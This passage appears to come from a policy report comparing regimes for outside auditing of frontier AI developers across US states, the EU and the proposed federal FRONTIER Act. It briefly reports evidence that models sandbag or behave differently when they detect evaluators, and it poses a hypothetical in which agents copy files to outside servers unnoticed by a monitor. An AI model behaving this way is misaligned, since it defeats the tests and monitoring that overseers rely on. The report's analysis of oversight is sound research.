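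Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The public does not receive these summaries. They partly fill the gap left by OpenAI barring Transluce from discussing its internal models publicly, although developers write the summaries themselves.

California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models hire an outside auditor every year. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

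### New York: an audit duty that did not survive

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. An early draft required large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on further amendments, which brought it much closer to California's law and did not restore the audit requirement.

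New York's law, like California's SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue. Its main provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose their use of third parties, but let developers choose those third parties and decide what they see. Penalties under New York's law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

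New York adds an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, so it knows how to question a regulated company. The office could help officials notice a weak framework or a misleading disclosure, but it does not replace an audit, because it will mostly work from documents prepared by the developers.

The amendments also removed a stronger rule, passed by the legislature in June, that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Applying it would have required judging whether a risk was unreasonable, which is the kind of question an adequacy assessment addresses. Without the rule, New York's law, like California's, mostly concerns whether a company has explained its approach and followed it.

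### Illinois: an audit by anyone competent

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which the other two states decided against. Every year from 2028, an auditor will check whether each large developer complies with the law and with its own safety framework. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, but there is no official list of auditors to choose from.

A developer might hire a cybersecurity consultancy that has spent years breaking into corporate networks for its clients but has never examined a test for biological weapons risk. The developer would presumably say the firm is competent to audit a framework that covers both cybersecurity and biological risks. If state officials disagree, they will probably find out who the auditor was only after the audit, and would then have to argue over what "demonstrated competence" means.

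A similar argument about a financial audit would usually be short, because an American listed company must use an accounting firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and anyone can look up whether a firm is registered. Registration settles whether the firm was allowed to do the audit, though it does not guarantee a good one. In Illinois, both sides would have to rely on the auditor's past work and on the opinions of other experts, who may disagree about how to evaluate frontier models.

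The requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards covers matters such as planning an audit, keeping records of evidence and avoiding conflicts of interest. An AI auditor can follow most of these standards today, but they do not specify how many attempts at getting round a safeguard make a fair test, or how to treat a model that seems to detect that it is being tested, so two auditors could follow the same standards and do very different amounts of work.

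The law passed in July 2026, and the field has about a year and a half to prepare before the first audits. Developers can also use that time to build relationships with the assessors they prefer, who will then know their systems far better than a newcomer would.

### The European Union: outside evaluators, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the government test a model itself. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category, a threshold that is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of the company's revenue. A company can try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not belong in the category.

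Providers of these models must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Act does not require providers to use outside evaluators. Its preamble allows either internal testing or independent external testing.

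The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets more specific expectations. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

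Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent outsiders evaluate its model. The outsiders are not required in two cases. The first is when, for the particular risk in question, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the code's assessment process. The second is when the signatory searched early but could not find anyone qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A signatory that relies on this second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

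Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating a full outside evaluation for every small update would waste scarce expertise, and a developer can't comply with a legal duty to hire qualified assessors if there are none. But the developer makes the initial judgement in each case. It decides whether the new model is as safe as the old one before any outsider has tested the new one. It also decides which applicants are good enough, so a report that nobody suitable applied might come from a company with high standards or from one trying to avoid assessment.

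Under the code, a qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect confidential commercial information. These criteria are more detailed than anything in the White House accord, but no authority certifies that an evaluator meets them. The signatory has to justify its choice of evaluator in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

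Evaluators get more access under the code than under the American arrangements. A signatory should give them enough access, information, time and resources to do the work. After releasing a model, it should also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the model's chain of thought if it has one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that last version matters because an evaluator who can test only the public one may learn that the model refuses dangerous questions, but not what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

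The publication requirements are weaker. The signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model. This should include any reports from outside evaluators that confidentiality allows, while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. The signatory publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

#### The Commission's own powers

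The Commission can also evaluate a model without the developer's consent when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its advisory panel of independent scientific experts. It can demand access through the model's API or by other technical means, including access to source code.

The Commission may appoint experts to carry out the evaluation. They must have relevant expertise, be independent of any AI provider and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Of the regimes covered here, this comes closest to official approval of an assessor, but the Commission appoints the experts for a particular evaluation on its own behalf. It does not license them, and developers need not choose their own evaluators from among them.

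If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the company withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is enough to incur a fine. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

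This is very different from METR's position at Anthropic or Transluce's at OpenAI, where the most an assessor could do about a refusal was tell readers. But the Commission's power is discretionary, so a developer could release several models without the Commission evaluating any of them. Illinois audits, by contrast, will happen every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

### An audit duty without certified auditors

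| Regime | Who is covered | What outsiders must check | Who qualifies | Who sees the findings | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether the company's controls work as intended | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | The company's board committee | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing; developers disclose how they use outsiders | No criteria | The public, through the developer's framework and model reports | 1 January 2026 |
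| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Nothing; developers disclose how they use outsiders | No criteria | The public, through the developer's disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's framework, every year | An independent auditor with demonstrated competence | The public, a state agency and the attorney general, with redactions | 2028 |
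| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model's systemic risks, with two exceptions | Evaluators who meet the code's criteria, in the signatory's judgement | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluation | Any provider of a general-purpose model; risk investigations only for models with systemic risk | Compliance or systemic risk, when the Commission decides to look | Commission staff or experts it appoints | The Commission | August 2026 |

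Illinois's law requires an audit without the government first deciding who is fit to carry one out. Legislators describe the kind of auditor required, the developer chooses one that seems to match, and officials can object later. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach with the largest online platforms and search engines, which must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors must have proven expertise and meet detailed rules on independence. For example, an auditor may not have sold the platform certain other services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The Act does not require auditors to have a licence, and the platforms have been publishing audit reports since 2024.

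A state that doesn't require auditors to be certified can pass its law before anyone has agreed on an examination or set up an agency to run it, and small specialist groups can compete for the work without first paying for accreditation. But any check on an auditor's competence then tends to come late. If an Illinois auditor misses a serious flaw for lack of expertise, the developer may already have relied on its report for months by the time officials notice. The main attraction of a register or a licence is that auditors are checked before they start. Lawmakers have proposed one or the other in California (SB 813 and AB 1405), Virginia (HB 797) and Congress (the FRONTIER Act).

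## How would the proposed federal licensing of auditors work?

The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official decide who may assess the largest AI developers. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act.

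The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan lists it as pending before Energy and Commerce. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also sought new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Trahan urged the committee to take up the bill and called existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", Whitford (2026) reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*. OpenAI also endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). But the House was slow with AI legislation generally. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached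 the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The text is still worth reading closely because a later Congress could reuse it and because it specifies many details that the White House accord leaves open. Fathom, which has a stake in the IVO model, calls the bill the most complete federal framework yet for outside verification of frontier AI.

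### Which developers need which auditor

Under the U.S. House text, any company that trains a model past the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Outside scrutiny depends on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
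|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Required outside scrutiny | None | Annual compliance audit by any competent third party | The same audit, plus continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO |

The top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute.

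A developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion and earned $400 million would need an annual audit but no IVO, however dangerous its models. A laboratory with the same spending but no revenue would not need an audit. The bill's requirements for model reports and incident reports do cover laboratories without revenue, which the earlier draft missed. The Canary commentary praises the bill for covering these laboratories, but its praise is correct only for the reports, not for audits.

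Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If someone found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### The annual compliance audit

Like the annual audit in Illinois, the federal one requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but not a licence. Under the federal bill, this competence includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

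The bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. For example, a developer could pay a flat fee of $2.5 million, but not $2 million plus a $500,000 bonus for a clean report. In practice, the rule would not stop an unspoken understanding that an auditor who pleases the developer will get next year's contract, because nobody could prove it.

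The auditor is entitled to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to work on the premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, describe any material departures from it and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

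To stop developers from passing with an undemanding framework, the bill directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. Each framework would have to cover, for example, how the developer sets its danger thresholds, secures its models against theft and decides whether to use a model internally. The auditor would therefore apply a standard that the developer wrote to meet the federal requirements, and nobody yet knows how strict those requirements would be.

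### Getting a licence and losing it

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The Canary commentary points out that the bill provides no money for the office. Large developers would pay fees when they registered with the department, but only enough to cover the cost of registration.

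An organisation that wants to become an IVO submits a plan. It must describe:

- the tests, measures and methods it would use to judge a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

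An applicant would propose its own methods and the Under Secretary would approve or reject them, so two IVOs with quite different approaches could both hold licences. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, counts this flexibility among the bill's strengths. The Under Secretary would still set minimum requirements for assessments.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must make two findings, one of which is that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill does not define independence, so it is unclear whether an organisation would qualify if it accepted free model access from developers, as METR does, or if most of its staff had come from the companies it would assess.

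The other finding is that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No applicant could meet this standard if officials read it literally, because an IVO can recommend safeguards but cannot install them. An Under Secretary who wanted to license IVOs would presumably read it as a requirement for sound methods, but one who opposed licensing could use the literal reading to reject every applicant.

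Panels of experts in particular risks, such as biological weapons, would advise on granting and revoking licences. This would help an office whose own staff might know little about virology, though the Under Secretary could ignore the advice.

The bill sets no expiry date for a licence, but it obliges the Under Secretary to revoke one after finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
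- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations under the bill;
- models it verified have not reached an acceptable level of risk mitigation.

An IVO has a defence against the last of these if it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. But it has no defence for an honest mistake. Suppose an IVO tests a model carefully with the best methods available and passes it, and six months later someone discovers a dangerous ability that no existing test could have revealed. On a plain reading, the IVO loses its licence. This gives IVOs a strong incentive to look hard for problems, but also an incentive to fill every report with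 recommendations, because each one might later save the licence. A developer that receives 200 recommendations may struggle to tell which ones matter.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO would test whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the cost-benefit analysis that federal agencies have done for decades, but the estimates are much less reliable.

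Take a model that should bring $10 billion of benefits, and suppose the only catastrophe it might contribute to would kill 100,000 people. American agencies commonly value a life at a little over $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million each, the deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the probability of the catastrophe is below

$10 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 1%.

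If one IVO puts the probability at 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes comfortably, but if another puts it at 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails badly. Competent people could reach either estimate from the same test results. A test might show that a model answers 80% of the laboratory questions that would stump an amateur weapon-maker, but turning this into a probability of mass death requires guesses about how many people want to build such a weapon, how many of them would use this model, and what else would stop them. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings.

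The benefits are also uncertain. The people best at finding dangerous behaviour in models have no special skill in forecasting economic gains, so an IVO might have to rely on the developer's forecast. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or whether to compare the model with no model or with a nearly equal rival. The choice of comparison could determine the result, because most of the benefits would arrive anyway if a competitor already sells something similar.

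The test also has a less obvious flaw. It compares total benefits with total risk, so a more useful model can pass with more avoidable risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion, its expected harm is $20 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that harm. The safeguard is clearly worth buying, but the model passes without it. An IVO would have no obligation to mention the safeguard, because the bill asks IVOs to recommend the corrections that are necessary to pass.

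Regulations could make the test less vague, for example by explaining how to count benefits. A vague test may also be better than a precise one that later proves to be a mistake. For now, though, a licence would certify that an IVO was qualified to apply a standard whose meaning is still unsettled.

### From a bad report to a response

Suppose a new Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on 1 March 2027. The licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO on 1 December 2027, the very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. An IVO must report at least every six months, so its first report might not arrive until 1 June 2029, more than two years after the bill became law. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO that could take on a client, these developers would never have to hire one.

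Say that this first report finds a serious weakness. The company's monitoring system often fails to notice when AI agents working inside the company copy files to outside servers. The IVO recommends that a person approve all such transfers. The deadlines would then be:

| Latest date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2029 | 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously |
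| 15 June | 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendation |
| 22 June | 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this response is adequate |
| 1 July | 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a follow-up report containing that opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report |
| 1 December | 183 | The IVO's next regular report is due |

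Simultaneous delivery on day 0 is a big change from the private agreements described earlier. The developer could not veto the report or keep it from the government, and the IVO would have to disclose in it any material limit on its access. The report would also have to cover models that the developer uses only internally.

The company might reply that human approval would slow its engineers down and that it will improve the monitor by the autumn instead. Even if the IVO decides that this is inadequate and says so in its opinion, the company does not have to add the human approvals. The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond, but its list of punishable violations does not include failure to carry out a recommended correction. No clause forbids a company to release or use a model that fails the benefits test. The company could be punished for lying about its plans if the lie amounted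 to a material misrepresentation in the follow-up report. Regulations might also specify when corrective action becomes mandatory, as the bill requires the Under Secretary to make rules on this subject but gives little detail.

Public pressure might push the company to act, but the duty to publish covers the IVO's regular report and not its later opinion on the company's response. Readers could learn on 1 July that the IVO had found a weakness without learning that it thought the proposed remedy inadequate.

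The company could redact the public copy to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and a few other interests, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full report to decide. No official had this power to review redactions when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

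#### Reports outside the cycle

AI can change a lot in six months, so the bill also requires supplemental reports. An IVO must send one within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that something the developer told the government has become untrue or misleading.

If the IVO learned on 10 September 2029 that further training had given a model much stronger hacking abilities, and decided the same day that its earlier finding no longer held, its report would be due by 17 September. The developer would reply by 24 September, the IVO would give its opinion by 1 October, and the developer would send its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by 8 October. The bill does not require anyone to publish any of these documents.

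The Under Secretary could order an additional assessment at any time, for instance to check an IVO's findings, see whether a developer had made the promised corrections, or follow up on a serious incident. The bill does not require the original IVO to carry it out, so an official who doubted the IVO's findings could get a second opinion. No outsider could do that with METR's study of AI research at Anthropic.

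This power matters because, as the Canary commentary notes, the bill gives the department no general power to subpoena a developer. But officials can demand an IVO's unredacted report and its supporting material, so the IVO would in practice be the government's main investigator. It would have a right to interview the developer's staff, but the bill omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so employees might reasonably hesitate to be frank.

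### When the danger is immediate

An IVO must refer an "imminent catastrophic risk" within 72 hours, after which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the model, even if only the developer uses it. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. It can ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

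An order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The weak point of the referral rule is the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk can be present long before any disaster. A model that might help someone build a weapon in five years arguably poses a present risk. On that reading, an IVO would have to refer almost every model that failed the benefits test, and the Secretary would soon stop treating referrals as emergencies. If "imminent" has its everyday meaning, an IVO would refer a model only when disaster seemed close, which may be too late for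 a model that can act in minutes. An IVO worried about its licence would probably refer too often.

The Secretary does not have to act on a referral. Only IVOs are required to make one, so this warning system covers about five companies, although the Secretary could issue an order against any frontier developer. If a smaller company's annual auditor discovered the same danger, the bill would not require the auditor to alert anyone.

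### What defiance would cost

Suppose a very large developer refuses to let its IVO examine an internal model and holds out for 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately:

30 days × $1 million = $30 million.

The smallest company in this tier has revenue of just over $5 billion across three years, or an average of about $1.67 billion a year. A fine of $30 million for a month's violation would be 1.8% of that annual average, which is unpleasant but affordable. A company with $30 billion of annual revenue would lose 0.1% of it, and might well pay that much to keep a valuable model secret for a month. The European Commission could fine the larger company up to 3% of annual turnover, or $900 million. Under the American bill, a single continuing violation would have to last 900 days to incur the same fine.

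Penalties would add up faster if a company committed several violations at once. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, which is probably the stronger threat because a company that defies one is in contempt of court and the judge can keep increasing the penalties. State attorneys general who choose to take part could bring cases too, which matters if the federal government loses interest in enforcement.

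The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything material, but sets no fine for doing so. A dishonest IVO would lose its licence and might face prosecution under the general law against false statements to federal officials.

### Who chooses and pays the IVO

The developer chooses its IVO from the licence holders. The bill's use of "retain" suggests that the developer also pays, but the bill does not specify how. The bans on tying payment to results and on financial interests appear only in the section on annual compliance audits, not in the section on IVOs.

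The Under Secretary would fill the gap by regulation. The rules must cover conflicts of interest, require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and make them audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The rules could also ban bonuses for favourable findings, limit how much of an IVO's income comes from one client, or forbid an IVO to sell consulting services to a company it assesses, but the text requires none of these. It therefore allows looser rules on payment for the IVO's assessment than for the annual audit, which would be odd because the assessment is more important.

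The bill also does not stop a developer from changing its IVO after a harsh report, or require it to explain the change. By contrast, an American listed company that changes its accountants must announce the change and disclose certain disagreements with them. A developer that wanted a gentler IVO could wait for its contract to end, and other IVOs would notice which one had lost a client. Critics regard this as a central weakness of licensed private auditing. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but thinks it lacks truly independent verification.

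The bill contains some protection against a captive IVO. The government receives each report directly, the Under Secretary can order a second assessment, and a lenient IVO risks its licence if a model later proves unsafe. These safeguards work best when there are many IVOs. If only two existed and each served two or three companies, officials would be reluctant to revoke either licence because doing so could leave half the industry without an assessor.

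The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would therefore report on the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, judge whether they had enough capacity, look for barriers to new entrants, evaluate how independent IVOs were of the AI industry and recommend changes to protect that independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, which in the earlier example is 1 March 2028, only three months after the first licence. By then, the office would have learned a good deal about barriers to entry but almost nothing about how IVOs behave once they depend on a client, so its later reports would be more useful.

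### Protection from lawsuits

The bill protects a licensed IVO from all federal and state claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. If a model contributes to a catastrophe, the victims could therefore rarely sue the IVO that assessed the model.

The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill borrows its definition from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. It requires that a person acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that made harm highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules cannot be found to have committed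 willful misconduct. The victim also cannot demand the IVO's internal documents, where the evidence of bad intent would be, until the IVO has had a chance to get the case dismissed.

IVOs are therefore fully protected from lawsuits over careless work. If an IVO forgot to test a model's hacking abilities and the model then helped shut down a regional power grid, people injured in the blackout could not sue the IVO for negligence. A business that lost $2 billion in the blackout could not sue the IVO at all, even if the IVO had lied, because the exception does not cover property.

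IVOs have a reasonable case for some protection, because claims after a catastrophe could exceed $1 billion, which a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not survive or easily insure against. Under ordinary liability, the most careful organisations might not apply, leaving the work to large consultancies or to firms with nothing to lose. But Congress could have capped damages, or protected IVOs only when they had taken reasonable care. With near-complete immunity, a careless IVO risks little besides its licence, so deterrence depends heavily on an Under Secretary's willingness to revoke it.

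The immunity does not cover developers, whom victims could still sue under ordinary law. The immunity clause also doesn't mention the unlicensed auditors who do the annual compliance audits. It is unclear whether subcontractors would be protected. A small biology laboratory that ran tests for an IVO would have to meet all the IVO's obligations for that work, but the clause refers only to licensed IVOs.

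### What would happen to state rules

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the sponsors want to block, so the Illinois audits due in 2028 would probably never happen.

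California has also acted before Congress on approving auditors. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Governor Newsom has enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate IVOs to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405, which covers the registration of AI auditors. The federal bill would forbid states from legislating on outside certification and verification of developers' work, which seems to describe SB 813 closely.

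One national system would spare developers from hiring separate auditors to satisfy several states. But the ban on state rules would apply as soon as the bill became law, while the federal compliance audits would begin up to a year later and the first IVO report might take more than two years. Developers could therefore be free of the state auditing rules before any federal auditor had started work. The Canary commentary adds that nothing in the bill ties the ban to the federal duties, so the ban could survive if a court struck down those duties.

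## What must exist before a government can certify auditors?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and would then approve or reject each applicant's methods. A state board can license dentists because dental schools already teach the work and dentists broadly agree on what a good filling looks like. An official licensing AI auditors in 2027 would have much less established training and professional agreement to rely on.

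A certifying authority would need criteria to audit against, valid tests, competence requirements, independence rules, secure access to developers' systems, a way to inspect the auditors' own work, enough qualified people, and funding. Independence rules are the most advanced, because accountants and other professions have had them for decades and AI auditors can copy them. Criteria and tests are the furthest behind, which delays much of the rest, because nobody can assess an auditor's competence without deciding what competent work is.

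### Criteria and tests

As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found "no universally accepted or sufficiently granular set of auditing criteria" for frontier AI. The main problem is a lack of detail. Company frameworks and the EU's code of practice already set out what an auditor should examine. So does the voluntary risk framework from America's standards institute, which Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* (2026) describes as the only generally recognised one. But an auditor also needs to know how much testing is enough, such as whether three people spending 40 hours attacking a safeguard is a serious test or a token one.

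The AI Evaluator Forum has made a start on standards for evaluators with AEF-1. It bars payment that depends on the result, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and covers what they should reveal about their access and any limits on publication. An authority could adopt most of this immediately, but AEF-1 mainly governs an evaluator's dealings with the AI developer and doesn't specify how the evaluator should judge a model.

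The tests themselves can be unreliable, because a model may have seen the questions during training or may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models no longer reveal this, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

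Small average effects make it hard for an official to approve a testing method as reliable when the specialists who use it are unsure how far to trust it, but today's tests can still be useful.

Brundage and colleagues suggest tracking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An authority could at least do this before issuing any licences. For example, it could give three applicants the complete file from a finished assessment and ask each one separately whether the risk was acceptable. If one said yes, one said no and one couldn't tell, the public would learn very little from a licence about whether to believe a particular auditor's verdict.

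### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also made the most developed proposal for grading the rigour of an audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

The levels are partly meant to address "abstraction errors," in which an auditor is right about the thing it examined but wrong about the company. Suppose a developer has a well-guarded public chatbot and a version for its own engineers that has fewer safeguards and can reach internal servers. A clean report on the chatbot would be accurate but would badly mislead anyone who took it as a verdict on the company. The same can happen if the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool a week after the audit.

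| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor does | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests one system from outside, with safety filters on and off; reads some internal documents; interviews key staff | There are no glaring problems with this system | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
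| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Repeats some of the company's tests; reads logs and full safety documents; interviews staff across departments; checks that the tested model is the one in use | The company did what it says it did, in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages; monitors continuously; can examine any decision | Conclusions about the whole company are very likely to be true | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
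| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspects hardware and tamper-evident records; visits without notice; uses several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has been trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are loose estimates. AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness but assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. The big step is to AAL-3, the first level meant to catch deception. Brundage and colleagues think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to check that the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

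They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might mean those that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

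METR's earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic resembled an AAL-2 audit in some ways, such as its length and its use of internal data and interviews, but it addressed a single question, whereas an AAL-2 audit would look at the company's safety practices much more broadly.

The proposal calls for an accredited organisation to lead an AAL-2 audit, but nobody yet accredits organisations to do this work. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, therefore depends on an accreditation body that someone still has to build.

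Its inventors call the scale a preliminary sketch, based on analogies with other industries and their own judgement. Several of them work for METR, Transluce or Apollo Research, which would gain from more demand for deep audits. I don't expect an official to write the scale into law as it stands, but attaching a level to each licence is still a good idea. A six-person group that is excellent at testing models might deserve a licence for AAL-1 but not for AAL-2, which also requires someone who can read a company's decision records and tell when its managers have ignored their own rules.

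### How far present assessments fall short

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed the state of outside assessments as of December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than the public. Companies' reports on new models often left out how outsiders had tested the models, and sometimes did not name the outsiders, so nobody could ask them for details. Companies frequently updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them.

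The assessments focused on what models could do and, increasingly, on what they tended to do. Few examined a company's safeguards, safety culture or risk management. Companies and evaluators usually did not publish a substantive threat model, an account of who might cause harm with a system and how. Without one, a reader may not know whether a model's score of 30% on a biology test is cause for concern.

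Access has since improved for a few evaluators at a few companies, as the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI show. But an official writing licensing rules would want to study many finished audits of whole companies, and hardly any exist.

### Who would do the work, and who would pay?

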